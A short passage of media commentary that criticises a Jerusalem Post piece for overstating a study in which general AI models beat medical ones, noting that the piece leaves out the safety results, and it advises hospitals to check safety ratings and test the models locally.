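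Readers can easily take such a result too far, as later coverage shows. In The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the oncologist Ido Wolf writes that general models won on every measure, and urges readers to trust proven performance over a medical label. He mentions higher ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity but gives no result for safety, the fourth criterion. A hospital choosing between these tools should look at the safety ratings first, then have its own clinicians compare the current versions on questions from its wards.
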